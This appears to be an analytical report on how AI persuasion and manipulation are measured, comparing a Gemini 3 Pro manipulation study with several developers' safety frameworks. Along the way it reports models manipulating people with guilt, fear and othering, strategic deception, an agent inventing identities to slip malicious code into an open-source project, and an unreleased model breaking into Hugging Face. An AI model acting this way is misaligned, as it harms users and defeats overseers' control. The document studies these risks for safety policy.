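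Asking to see an adviser is a poor measure of harm, because someone who checks a tip with a professional before acting on it may be protecting herself from manipulation.

### Large effects in finance, small ones in health

An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common after a conversation than after the cards. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that is unlikely to be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

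| Outcome | Rate with cards | Odds ratio, model told to manipulate | Odds ratio, model given only a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 1.46* | 1.39* |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 2.10* | 1.83* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 1.34* | 1.25* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 4.76* | 3.53* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 3.44* | 3.05* |
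| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 1.52* | 1.38* |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 1.04 | 0.73* |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 1.42* | 0.79 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The finance effects are large. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, compared with 62% after talking to the model given only a goal and 65% after talking to the model told to manipulate. Some of the effect may be fair persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have let people work through technical details that the cards left unexplained.

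In health, the model with only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, but that doesn't show that people resist manipulation about their health. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the cards in the other two subjects. Participants also rated the knowledge of the model with only a goal at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.3 in public policy. The researchers think its safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information it was given, which would have made it duller to talk to.

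A tester who ran only the health studies would have concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had little persuasive capability, but the finance studies alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. So a measurement of capability in one subject can't stand in even for a measurement of capability in another.

The researchers also found differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more willing to act, although their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons pool all three groups, including people who only read cards, so they may reflect how readily people in each country sign a petition or give up a bonus rather than how strongly the model affected them.

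### What the 8.8% measures

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model judge every reply in the public policy conversations. It looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- attempts to make someone doubt her own perception
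- attempts to make her doubt the people and institutions around her.

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common cues.

The 8.8% is the share of Gemini's replies that contained manipulative cues when the model had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive. Because the model was given that goal, the figure doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people without being asked. If cues appeared independently in each reply, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one.

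The figure closest to ordinary use comes from simulated conversations, in which another model played the participant. In one version, Gemini had instructions only to help the user reach a decision, and the judge found cues in 1.9% of its replies. The simulated rates were 64.5% when Gemini was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal, both more than twice as high as with real people. The rate for a model that is simply helping real people may therefore be lower than 1.9%. The 1.9% figure covers only conversations about public policy, because the researchers had not checked the judge on the other two subjects and did not count cues there.

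The judge's accuracy depends on how clear the case is. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, they agreed with the judge only slightly more than expected by chance, and with the lay labellers even less.

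The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the ranking of the conditions is probably right. The judge flagged only 1.9% of replies from a model that was trying to help, so false alarms probably don't account for most of the 8.8%, unless persuasive writing causes many more of them.

### More manipulation, similar results

In public policy conversations, telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of its replies that contained manipulative cues, compared with giving it only a goal. Yet the two groups that talked to the model didn't differ reliably on any of the four outcomes measured there. For instance, 40.3% of people signed the petition when the model was told to manipulate, and 38.8% when it had only a goal. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testers have to measure propensity and efficacy separately, because neither reliably predicts the other.

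Across all three subjects, three of the 12 comparisons did show a reliable difference, each time in favour of the model with orders to manipulate:

- In finance, it strengthened the beliefs of 49% of people, compared with 42% for the model with only a goal.
- In health, it strengthened the beliefs of 59%, compared with 50%.
- Also in health, it flipped the beliefs of 55%, compared with 41%.

We can't tell whether manipulative cues caused these differences, because nobody counted cues in finance or health. The model given just a goal was also the only one told not to deceive, so freedom to mislead may have mattered more than appeals to guilt or fear.

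Manipulation may still have added something in the other nine comparisons. The model with orders to manipulate did at least as well in all 12, which suggests a small benefit, although the results aren't independent because each person contributed to several. The studies were also too small to rule out a benefit. The margin of error on the difference in petition signing is about four points either way, so orders to manipulate might have added as much as five points. That is about as much as a conversation with the model that had only a goal added to what the cards achieved.

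An earlier comparison between two models supports the same conclusion. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), versions of Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, whether or not they were told to persuade. A study with 610 British participants found no reliable difference in how far the models changed people's beliefs or behaviour, though a study of that size could easily miss a modest difference.

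So a tester who only counted cues would have expected a much bigger difference in outcomes than the researchers found, while one who only measured outcomes in public policy could have missed that the model was manipulating people three times as often. Missing this matters even if the extra manipulation changed nobody's mind, because failed manipulation is still a process harm.

### Which cues went with a change of mind

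The researchers also checked whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed more in conversations that contained a particular cue. Othering and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant were both associated with more belief change. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour.

We can't safely conclude from these results that guilt doesn't work and that developers should worry about othering instead, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple tests. At the usual standard of significance, about one test in 20 will look positive by chance when there is no real effect. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

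Even a correct correlation might not show what effect the cue has. The model chose when to use guilt, and may have used it mostly with people who were already resisting. Their resistance would then explain both the model's use of guilt and their lack of change. Similarly, the model might have used othering more with people who were already warming to the argument. A researcher could test whether guilt itself has an effect by giving two versions of the model the same goal, allowing only one to use guilt, and randomly assigning participants to them.

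### From low capability to low risk

Capability thresholds rely on a different substitution, in which a capability test stands in for an assessment of the whole risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that such a model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. Other developers reason similarly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists capability thresholds as a common element of 12 developers' policies.

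Applied to persuasion, the argument has two premises: severe harm through persuasion requires a model that persuades well, and this model doesn't persuade well. So neither a propagandist using it nor the model itself can do severe harm by persuading people. The argument is attractive because it covers both misuse and unprompted manipulation without requiring anyone to predict what users will ask for or how the model will behave.

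The argument holds when a plan depends on one well-guarded person. Suppose a thief needs the treasurer of a particular charity to approve a large transfer. She checks every request by telephone and will report anything suspicious, so he gets perhaps three attempts. If the model has one chance in a thousand of convincing her each time, the plan has about a 0.3% chance of success. Writing the messages faster or more cheaply won't help him. She is also equally hard to convince whether he or the model came up with the plan.

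But the argument fails if the thief doesn't mind which charity he robs. If he tries once with each of 5,000 equally careful treasurers, he has a better than 99% chance of convincing at least one. The same reasoning applies to the Mythos 5 agent that pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. That maintainer refused, but an agent that could approach thousands of projects would need only one maintainer to give in.

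A weak persuader may also deceive a single wary person if it has other skills. For example, a model that can break into the email account of the charity's director can send the treasurer a request from it. She may approve the request because it appears to come from the director, even if the model would lose any debate with her. A developer would have to test hacking and persuasion together to discover this.

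Google DeepMind has used the same kind of argument about deception. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. The model had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges.

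This reasoning is convincing for a plan in which the model must evade monitoring for weeks. It's less convincing for a single lie, which requires little stealth when the user has no reason to check. The company accepted that the deception could affect users in rare real situations, so its conclusion was only about severe harm.

### Cheap volume

The premise that severe harm requires a good persuader is weakest for influence operations. If a model lets a propagandist reach ten times as many people, the campaign can have the same total effect even if each message is a tenth as persuasive as the ones his staff used to write. The Russian site DCWeekly gained from a model in roughly this way, by producing more content rather than more persuasive content.

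Most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 reached few people, so someone who defends thresholds can reply that volume has done little damage so far. That is a good reason to think the risk is currently modest. But if it is modest because platforms remove fake accounts and people ignore most of what they see, the models' persuasive ability has little to do with it. The risk could then grow without any change in a developer's low capability score, for example if a large platform stopped removing fake accounts.

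Akbulut and colleagues' results can't settle whether one measurement can stand in for another. They tested Gemini 3 Pro only as a manipulator in conversation, and say they did not assess it as a tool for producing content for influence campaigns. King, describing the study for Google DeepMind, says the researchers simulated misuse by explicitly prompting the model to manipulate. A propagandist might give the same order, but the study compared the model's effect with that of information cards, so it gives no uplift figure.

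### Vulnerable people and long conversations

An average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a companion app with ten million users has no effect on the views of 99% of them, but over several months it persuades the other 1%, 100,000 lonely people who trust it, to cut off their families. A capability test with 1,000 users would include about ten of these people. If each of them moved by 30 points on a 100-point scale, the average would rise by 0.3 points, which is too little to detect. A ten-minute test might not move them at all.

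This worry is more than theoretical. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to give harmful encouragement only to the most susceptible 2% of simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of vulnerable people, companionship, romance and mental health to future work.

The companion app's model could fairly be described as highly capable, since it is very persuasive with the people it harms. In that case, the test failed and the argument from low capability is sound. But the argument would be much harder to use, because a developer would have to show that a model can't persuade the most susceptible people over months of contact. Nobody can ethically run that experiment in full. King says that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held beliefs.

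One could also reply that the isolation of 100,000 people, however sad, is not the kind of severe harm that safety frameworks exist to prevent. That depends on how severe a harm must be for a framework to cover it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which is one reason they measured low-level harm. A developer that excludes such cases from its framework needs another policy to cover them, and it can't use a capability threshold to check whether that policy is working.

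### From high capability to high risk

Conversely, a highly persuasive model is not necessarily dangerous, because a model may be able to do something it hardly ever does. Two hypothetical models, for example, might each hold 100 million conversations a year.

| | Share of conversations with manipulation | Share of attempts that succeed | People successfully manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly persuasive model | 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 |
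| Mediocre model | 5% | 2% | 100,000 |

The mediocre model manipulates 20 times as many people as the persuasive one, although a capability test would rank it as much safer. The persuasive model is still not harmless, and it could have up to 50,000 victims even if a test of 3,000 conversations found no manipulation.

Now suppose the persuasive model is also hard to misuse. It refuses almost every request to manipulate, the developer monitors accounts well, and nobody outside the company can copy the model. The risk from propagandists is then low too. Google DeepMind allows for such cases. It can release a model that crosses one of its misuse thresholds if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, after considering how often the model refuses, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), how widely available it will be, and what other public models offer.

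The model's good behaviour is less durable than its ability, though. Someone who steals the model can fine-tune away its refusals. Even without retraining, instructions can change how often a model manipulates. In the simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro's cue rate rose from 1.9% to 64.5% when its task changed from helping the user make a decision to manipulating her. A low rate of unprompted manipulation therefore doesn't show that a model is hard to misuse.

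A high capability score should lead a developer to check its safeguards, even if the model behaves well. The score indicates how much damage could follow if the safeguards failed, but the developer needs other evidence to estimate how likely they are to fail. The developer also needs to know how much of the score came from fair persuasion.

A tester who has one of the three measurements can infer the following about the others.

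| From | To | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Propensity | If the model persuades poorly, its manipulation will seldom work on people like those tested | That it seldom tries |
| Propensity | Capability | If the model uses a tactic unasked, it is able to produce that tactic | That the tactic changes minds, or that a model that rarely manipulates would be bad at it |
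| Capability | Uplift | A model that persuades better than an actor's own staff could help him, if he can get it to comply | That a weak persuader gives no uplift, since it may save labour, or that a strong one adds much to a free rival |
| Uplift | Capability | If people who see a campaign's messages are more likely to sign when a model writes them, the model probably writes more persuasively than the campaign's staff | That a rise in total signatures came from better persuasion, since it may have come from more messages |
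| Propensity | Uplift | A model that manipulates when given only a goal may supply pressure that a campaigner had not thought of | That a model that rarely manipulates unasked will refuse when ordered to |
| Uplift | Propensity | Very little, if the people in the study ordered the manipulation | That the model would manipulate anyone without such orders |

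## Which of the three current safety frameworks track

Capability, propensity and uplift don't reliably predict one another, so a safety framework covers only the ones its clauses specify. A heading such as "harmful manipulation" doesn't show which ones are covered. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used that heading in 2026, but with different tests and consequences.

### How to read a clause

Four questions usually establish what a clause covers:

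- What property does it name? "Can", "enables" and "capable of" point to capability, while "propensity", "tendency" and "rate" point to behaviour. "Uplift" and "additional harm" imply a comparison, and the reader should find out with what.
- Whose aim does it assume? It may be a malicious user's, the model's, or nobody's in particular.
- What evidence would trip it? Some clauses give a number. Others leave the decision to the developer's judgement.
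- What follows? The developer might hold the model back, add safeguards, write a report or do nothing definite.

A hypothetical clause might read, "We will not release a model that can talk most people out of their savings unless our safeguards prevent it." This clause tracks capability, so it applies equally to a model used by a fraudster and to one that cons people by itself. Testing whether a model can talk people out of their savings would be unethical, so the developer would have to use a stand-in, such as a £1 bonus, and decide what the result implies about savings. If the model has the capability, its release depends on the safeguards. But the clause doesn't cover a model that tries to con one user in ten and usually fails.

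When the heading a threshold is listed under doesn't match the evidence used to test it, the evidence is the better guide to which risk the developer is tracking. For example, a developer that lists a threshold under misuse but tests only conversations is tracking what the model can do in conversations.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion as a risk category in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion the model could match, because it reasoned that the model could then produce persuasive content up to that standard at almost no cost.

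| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Campaigns, biased journalists and scammers would gain a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
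| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Something that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

The levels measure capability, but the reasons for them are mostly about misuse and depend heavily on cost, which the levels don't measure. A new model that writes op-eds no better than the last one but runs a thousand fake accounts more cheaply stays at the same level.

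OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing one only if it scored High or below. It planned to run the same tests on versions without safeguards, including copies fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Because refusals could lower the score that determined release, the release decision depended on whether the model complied with requests as well as on its capability.

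A researcher can test for Medium by comparing a model's writing with real op-eds. High is much harder to test for, because nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is and OpenAI did not say who would count as one. The 2026 models that beat champion debaters and professional canvassers are clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person in conversation. But most of their effect on opinions faded within months, and the definition of High gives no way to decide whether they qualify. OpenAI called its levels speculative. It rated GPT-4o and o3-mini Medium, the highest rating at which it could release them.

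OpenAI also put its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) into the persuasion category, though none of the four definitions mentions either. If a test in this category found that a model often lied to its users without being told to, but so clumsily that nobody believed it, the model could still be rated Low.

### Where persuasion went in April 2025

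OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in the April 2025 version of the framework because it did not meet the five criteria introduced in that version. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published guidelines for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

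The restrictions and investigations address misuse, while the Model Spec mainly addresses how models behave. None of them depends on how persuasive a model is. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, but no result from those studies automatically affects a release. The old levels measured capability, so of the three risks, that is the one that lost its threshold.

Parts of the old category remain under other names. The April 2025 version has five research categories for abilities that OpenAI wants to understand better before it sets thresholds, and two of them are relevant here.

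"Long-range Autonomy" is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a human directing it. OpenAI includes successful social engineering where the attack needs it. This is still an ability, but the model uses it to carry out its own plan instead of supplying persuasive text to a campaigner.

"Undermining Safeguards" covers a model's "ability and propensity" to act against the safeguards placed on it, for instance by deceiving people or colluding with the models that oversee it. OpenAI uses the same phrase for sandbagging. In both cases OpenAI does track propensity, but only for behaviour directed at its own controls.

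Whether manipulation falls under one of OpenAI's categories therefore depends largely on what the model is trying to get from a person. If an OpenAI model talked an engineer into switching off a monitor, that would be evidence under Undermining Safeguards. If it invented false identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project, as Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, that would be relevant to Long-range Autonomy. However, the Mythos 5 attempt failed, and OpenAI's definition refers to successful attacks. The chatbot that pressures a resident to sign a petition so that it can book a hall fits neither category.

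Research categories have no levels, but they still affect what OpenAI requires when a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI then requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment, and the case for those safeguards must hold up despite any ability or propensity to undermine them that testers have found. In 2025, OpenAI said it had no model at Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, put Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are also at that level. Both requirements should therefore apply to OpenAI's leading models because of their hacking ability.

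Propensity does not determine whether a model crosses one of OpenAI's capability thresholds, but once a model has crossed one, evidence about its behaviour can help OpenAI justify releasing it. For example, the company can argue that the model has shown few enough signs of deception or scheming.

### Manipulation without tiers

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company manages its most serious risks, but the new framework does list harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control.

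OpenAI's clause defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. These are things people do with a model, so the clause is mainly about misuse. A companion app that learned in training to make users feel guilty about leaving might count as distorting behaviour, but it is very different from OpenAI's examples.

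OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It does not yet estimate how severe or how probable harm from manipulation would be, although it does so for the other three risks.

In practice, the evidence that matters is the discovery of a campaign, which would probably lead to an investigation and a ban. OpenAI says it will not release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and this includes manipulation. But it has not said what test result would show that the manipulation risk was too high.

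The two documents also set different thresholds for severity. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risks covered by the newer document include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This lower threshold covers more cases, though few influence operations could be shown to have caused even that much harm.

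Some manipulation by a model acting alone would fall under loss of control instead. OpenAI's tiers for that risk include a model's ability to deceive, from simple deception in heavily prompted scenarios to evading human control so well that monitoring can't reliably detect it. OpenAI's definition of the risk also covers autonomous conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human did it, so an agent that decided on its own to trick a charity's treasurer out of a large sum might count. The tiers describe abilities, so a model that often tries to deceive its users but is usually caught could remain in the lowest one.

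### OpenAI's rewrite since August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two events prompted the decision: OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

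The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. OpenAI applied its thresholds to Astra in September and its three tracked categories to the GPT-6.2 models after that. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, mentions that a framework for safety cases is in preparation. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable.

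The changes so far give more weight to how models behave. Constantin describes new monitoring that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do. This is a familiar weakness of capability thresholds. When a developer also uses its estimate of a model's capability to decide how closely to monitor it, an underestimate can make both the threshold and the monitoring fail.

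OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Its examples concern models that cheat, escape or reach the internet, not models that manipulate users. Still, OpenAI has accepted that a model's tendencies can delay its development, and it could extend the same reviews to manipulation.

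OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 2026 version has five core values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. Models should help users make their own decisions. This is the closest OpenAI comes to a rule against unprompted manipulation, and the hall-booking chatbot would plainly break it. But it is a training goal that sets no maximum rate of manipulation and states no consequence for a model's release, and OpenAI says current models do not yet fully meet it.

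### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind still has a threshold for manipulation. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur "over the course of interactions with the model", and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale.

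The property tracked here is capability. The word "additional" makes it partly uplift too, because the company compares the harm with a world without generative AI, according to a footnote. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached the level, the company also considers what other public models can do. A model could therefore reach the level because it is far more dangerous than having no generative AI, and still be released because a rival's model is just as dangerous and less well guarded.

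The manipulation level does not specify who would be using the model. The company's level for CBRN weapons does, because it refers to uplift to people with low to medium resources. An evaluator can recruit such people and compare what they achieve with and without the model. The manipulation level describes only what happens to people who interact with the model, so an evaluator can test it on an audience without recruiting anyone to act as a propagandist.

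Yet Google DeepMind places this level under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. The heading and the wording cover different cases:

| Case | Does the misuse heading cover it? | Does the wording of the level cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A propagandist has a model write thousands of articles for fake news sites | Yes | No, because readers never interact with the model |
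| A propagandist sends out a chatbot to argue with voters | Yes | Yes, if the effects and the harm are large enough |
| A companion app learns in training to isolate its users, and nobody intended it | Doubtful, because there is no threat actor | Yes, if the effects and the harm are large enough |

The articles are the most serious omission, because they are among the most common things influence operations ask models for. Google DeepMind could test for this by comparing how much a small team publishes, and how many people it reaches, with and without the model. The company's large study of Gemini 3 Pro tested only conversations, not the production of campaign content. This fits the wording of the level, but someone who reads only the heading could think the company had tested for propaganda in general.

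The wording also leaves a lot to judgement, since the framework gives no figure for a "substantial" change and no list of high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a level, and sets an alert threshold somewhat below that level. The company calls the whole manipulation level exploratory and says it may change the level substantially.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company concluded that the model had not reached the level. That is reasonable, because although the model changed many people's minds about which of two investment funds was better, the funds were imaginary and nobody stood to lose more than a small bonus. But outsiders can't tell which result would have reversed the conclusion. They don't know whether changing 80% of people's choices instead of 65% would have been enough, or whether the money would have had to be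 real.

If a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for its weights, the numbers that make up the model. This is a standard from the research institute RAND with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The company did not recommend stronger security because harm from manipulation would build up slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. Before releasing the model publicly, the company would also need safeguards, a safety case and approval from the responsible governance body.

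Some duties begin slightly earlier, when a model reaches the alert threshold. The company then assesses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. But the alert threshold is meant to give early warning of severe harm. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, and applied them to CBRN weapons and misalignment. Manipulation has no tracked level, although the company may add more. Such a level would suit a model that defrauds or isolates thousands of people without threatening society as a whole.

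### Where propensities count for Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind uses evidence about a model's propensities when it assesses misalignment, but not when it assesses manipulation. For a model that has reached a misuse level, it considers the safeguards and outside circumstances, including how often people have tried such misuse before. For misalignment, it also considers how likely the model is to misbehave, and it can accept a model because the model very probably lacks the propensities needed for serious harm.

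However, this happens only after a model reaches a certain capability level. For misalignment, the tracked level requires enough stealth and awareness of its own situation that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues in 1.9% of replies when told only to help a simulated user decide. If that rate rose to 20% in the next model while persuasiveness and stealth stayed the same, the model would be no closer to the manipulation level, because it could do no more than before, and no closer to the misalignment level either. The current levels would therefore not require the company to act. It might still add a rule, since it lists propensities among the things it considers when looking for new kinds of risk, and its other safety policies might well deal with the problem.

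### The EU Code of Practice

Much of the shared wording in these documents comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess. OpenAI's second document uses the same four as its headings.

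The Code describes harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The Code gives particular attention to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

This covers more than the Google DeepMind level because it includes concerns besides conversations, and mass-produced articles can count. It is also more explicit than OpenAI's definition about single powerful targets. A campaign of false messages aimed at one central banker would fit, even if it had no effect on public opinion. The word "enabling" suggests someone else is doing the distorting, so the description fits misuse best.

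An appendix on the sources of systemic risk covers propensities, which it lists separately from capabilities. The capabilities include the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive.

Signatories then set risk tiers, which they must define by capabilities and may also define by propensities. A developer can therefore include a maximum rate of unprompted manipulation in a tier. Google DeepMind defines its manipulation level by capability alone, and OpenAI has no manipulation tier.

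### Anthropic and xAI

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because it thought researchers did not yet understand models' ability to persuade well enough. Its December 2025 compliance framework for California's law covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. A model that deceived Anthropic's staff to sabotage their work would be relevant to the last two.

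Anthropic nevertheless publishes more than most developers about manipulation, in its system cards and misuse reports. But a developer can measure something carefully without promising to act if it finds a particular result, so readers need to check separately whether it has made that promise.

xAI has tried the opposite approach, with a firm limit on a behaviour. Under the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework, it would release a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK. This benchmark first establishes what a model believes by asking neutral questions. It then puts the model under pressure, for example by giving it a job in which the truth is inconvenient, and checks whether it contradicts itself.

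The property is how often a model lies, and this clause is the easiest to apply of those discussed here because a tester with access to the benchmark and the model can check the result against the limit. But the limit is very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The pressure to lie also comes from human-written instructions, some of which come close to telling the model to lie, so the score mixes propensity with compliance. Lying is also only one form of manipulation. A companion chatbot could manipulate a user by truthfully reminding her how many evenings she had left it "alone", without raising its dishonesty rate.

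### The documents side by side

| Document | Property | Whose aim | What would trip it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 (superseded) | Persuasive effect of a model's content | Mostly a user's | A rating of High or Critical | No release unless safeguards bring the rating down to Medium |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Ability to use social engineering in an attack; ability and propensity to undermine safeguards | The model's | No level set | Stronger proof of safeguards, if the model is High or Critical in another area |
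| OpenAI, May 2026 | Use in influence operations | A user's | No tier set; in practice, discovery of a campaign | Investigation and bans |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour through interaction | A threat actor's, by its heading | The company's judgement of effects and severe harm | Security, safeguards and a safety case |
| EU Code, 2025 | Capability; propensity if the developer chooses | Mostly a user's | Tiers that each developer sets | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable |
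| Anthropic, 2024 policy and 2025 compliance framework | None specific to persuasion | None | None | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Rate of lying under pressure | Partly the person's who applies the pressure | 50% or more on MASK | No release |

### What a threshold can hold

Persuasion capability is the easiest of the three risks to set a threshold for, because a developer can test it before release and the result does not depend on who will use the model. The threshold has to specify how hard testers must try to elicit the capability and which behaviour they must measure. Otherwise a developer could stay below it by testing with a weak prompt, or could measure changes in opinion when the danger is that people will hand over money.

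A threshold can also cover propensity, but only as a rate in situations that the developer names in advance. Suppose a developer promises not to release a booking assistant unless testers are 95% confident that it manipulates people in fewer than 1% of conversations. With 300 test conversations, the assistant passes only if the testers find no manipulation. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, which is within the limit, would fail about 78% of the time. With 3,000 conversations, an assistant can pass with up to 20 cases of manipulation, and the same assistant would pass about 92% of the time.

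The promise would cover only booking. The developer would need further limits for companionship, sales and long unsupervised tasks, and would have to account for lonely and dependent users, whose results an average can hide. It would also have to check that the assistant wasn't behaving well only because it had recognised the test. All this is feasible but takes much more work than producing a single capability score, which may be one reason xAI borrowed an existing benchmark.

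Much of misuse depends on things outside the model, such as free rival models and how strictly platforms remove fake accounts, so a threshold can include misuse only by making fixed assumptions about them. Google DeepMind makes some such assumptions for CBRN weapons by specifying how well resourced the actors are.

A similar clause for influence operations might require the developer to assess whether a team of five, with £50,000 and the model's normal safeguards, could reach as many people in a month as a team of 50 without AI. Before release, testers could compare how much the two teams produce. To assess reach, they would need figures from the platforms, and the developer would have to repeat the assessment whenever those figures changed.

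## Which of the three each argument for removal addresses

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it gave its reasons in one short passage. Its Model Spec already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views, and the company backs that rule with safeguards. It studies how its models persuade and relate to people, and it investigates misuse, including influence operations. It believes many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also reserves the framework for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, which it says persuasion risks don't meet.

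An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI gave another argument for removal in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. In May 2026, OpenAI added that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

Most of these arguments are reasonable answers to what to do about propagandists, but fewer address how persuasive a model is or whether it manipulates people without being asked to.

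### Rules for users and rules for models

OpenAI first argues that it already forbids political manipulation. That rule would make a threshold unnecessary only if users and models followed it and the serious harm were political.

The rule "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" is mostly about misuse. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules that outrank anything a developer or user asks for. To facilitate something is to help someone else do it, so under this rule a model should refuse a campaigner who asks for such help. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds a promise, also about misuse, not to let anyone use the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

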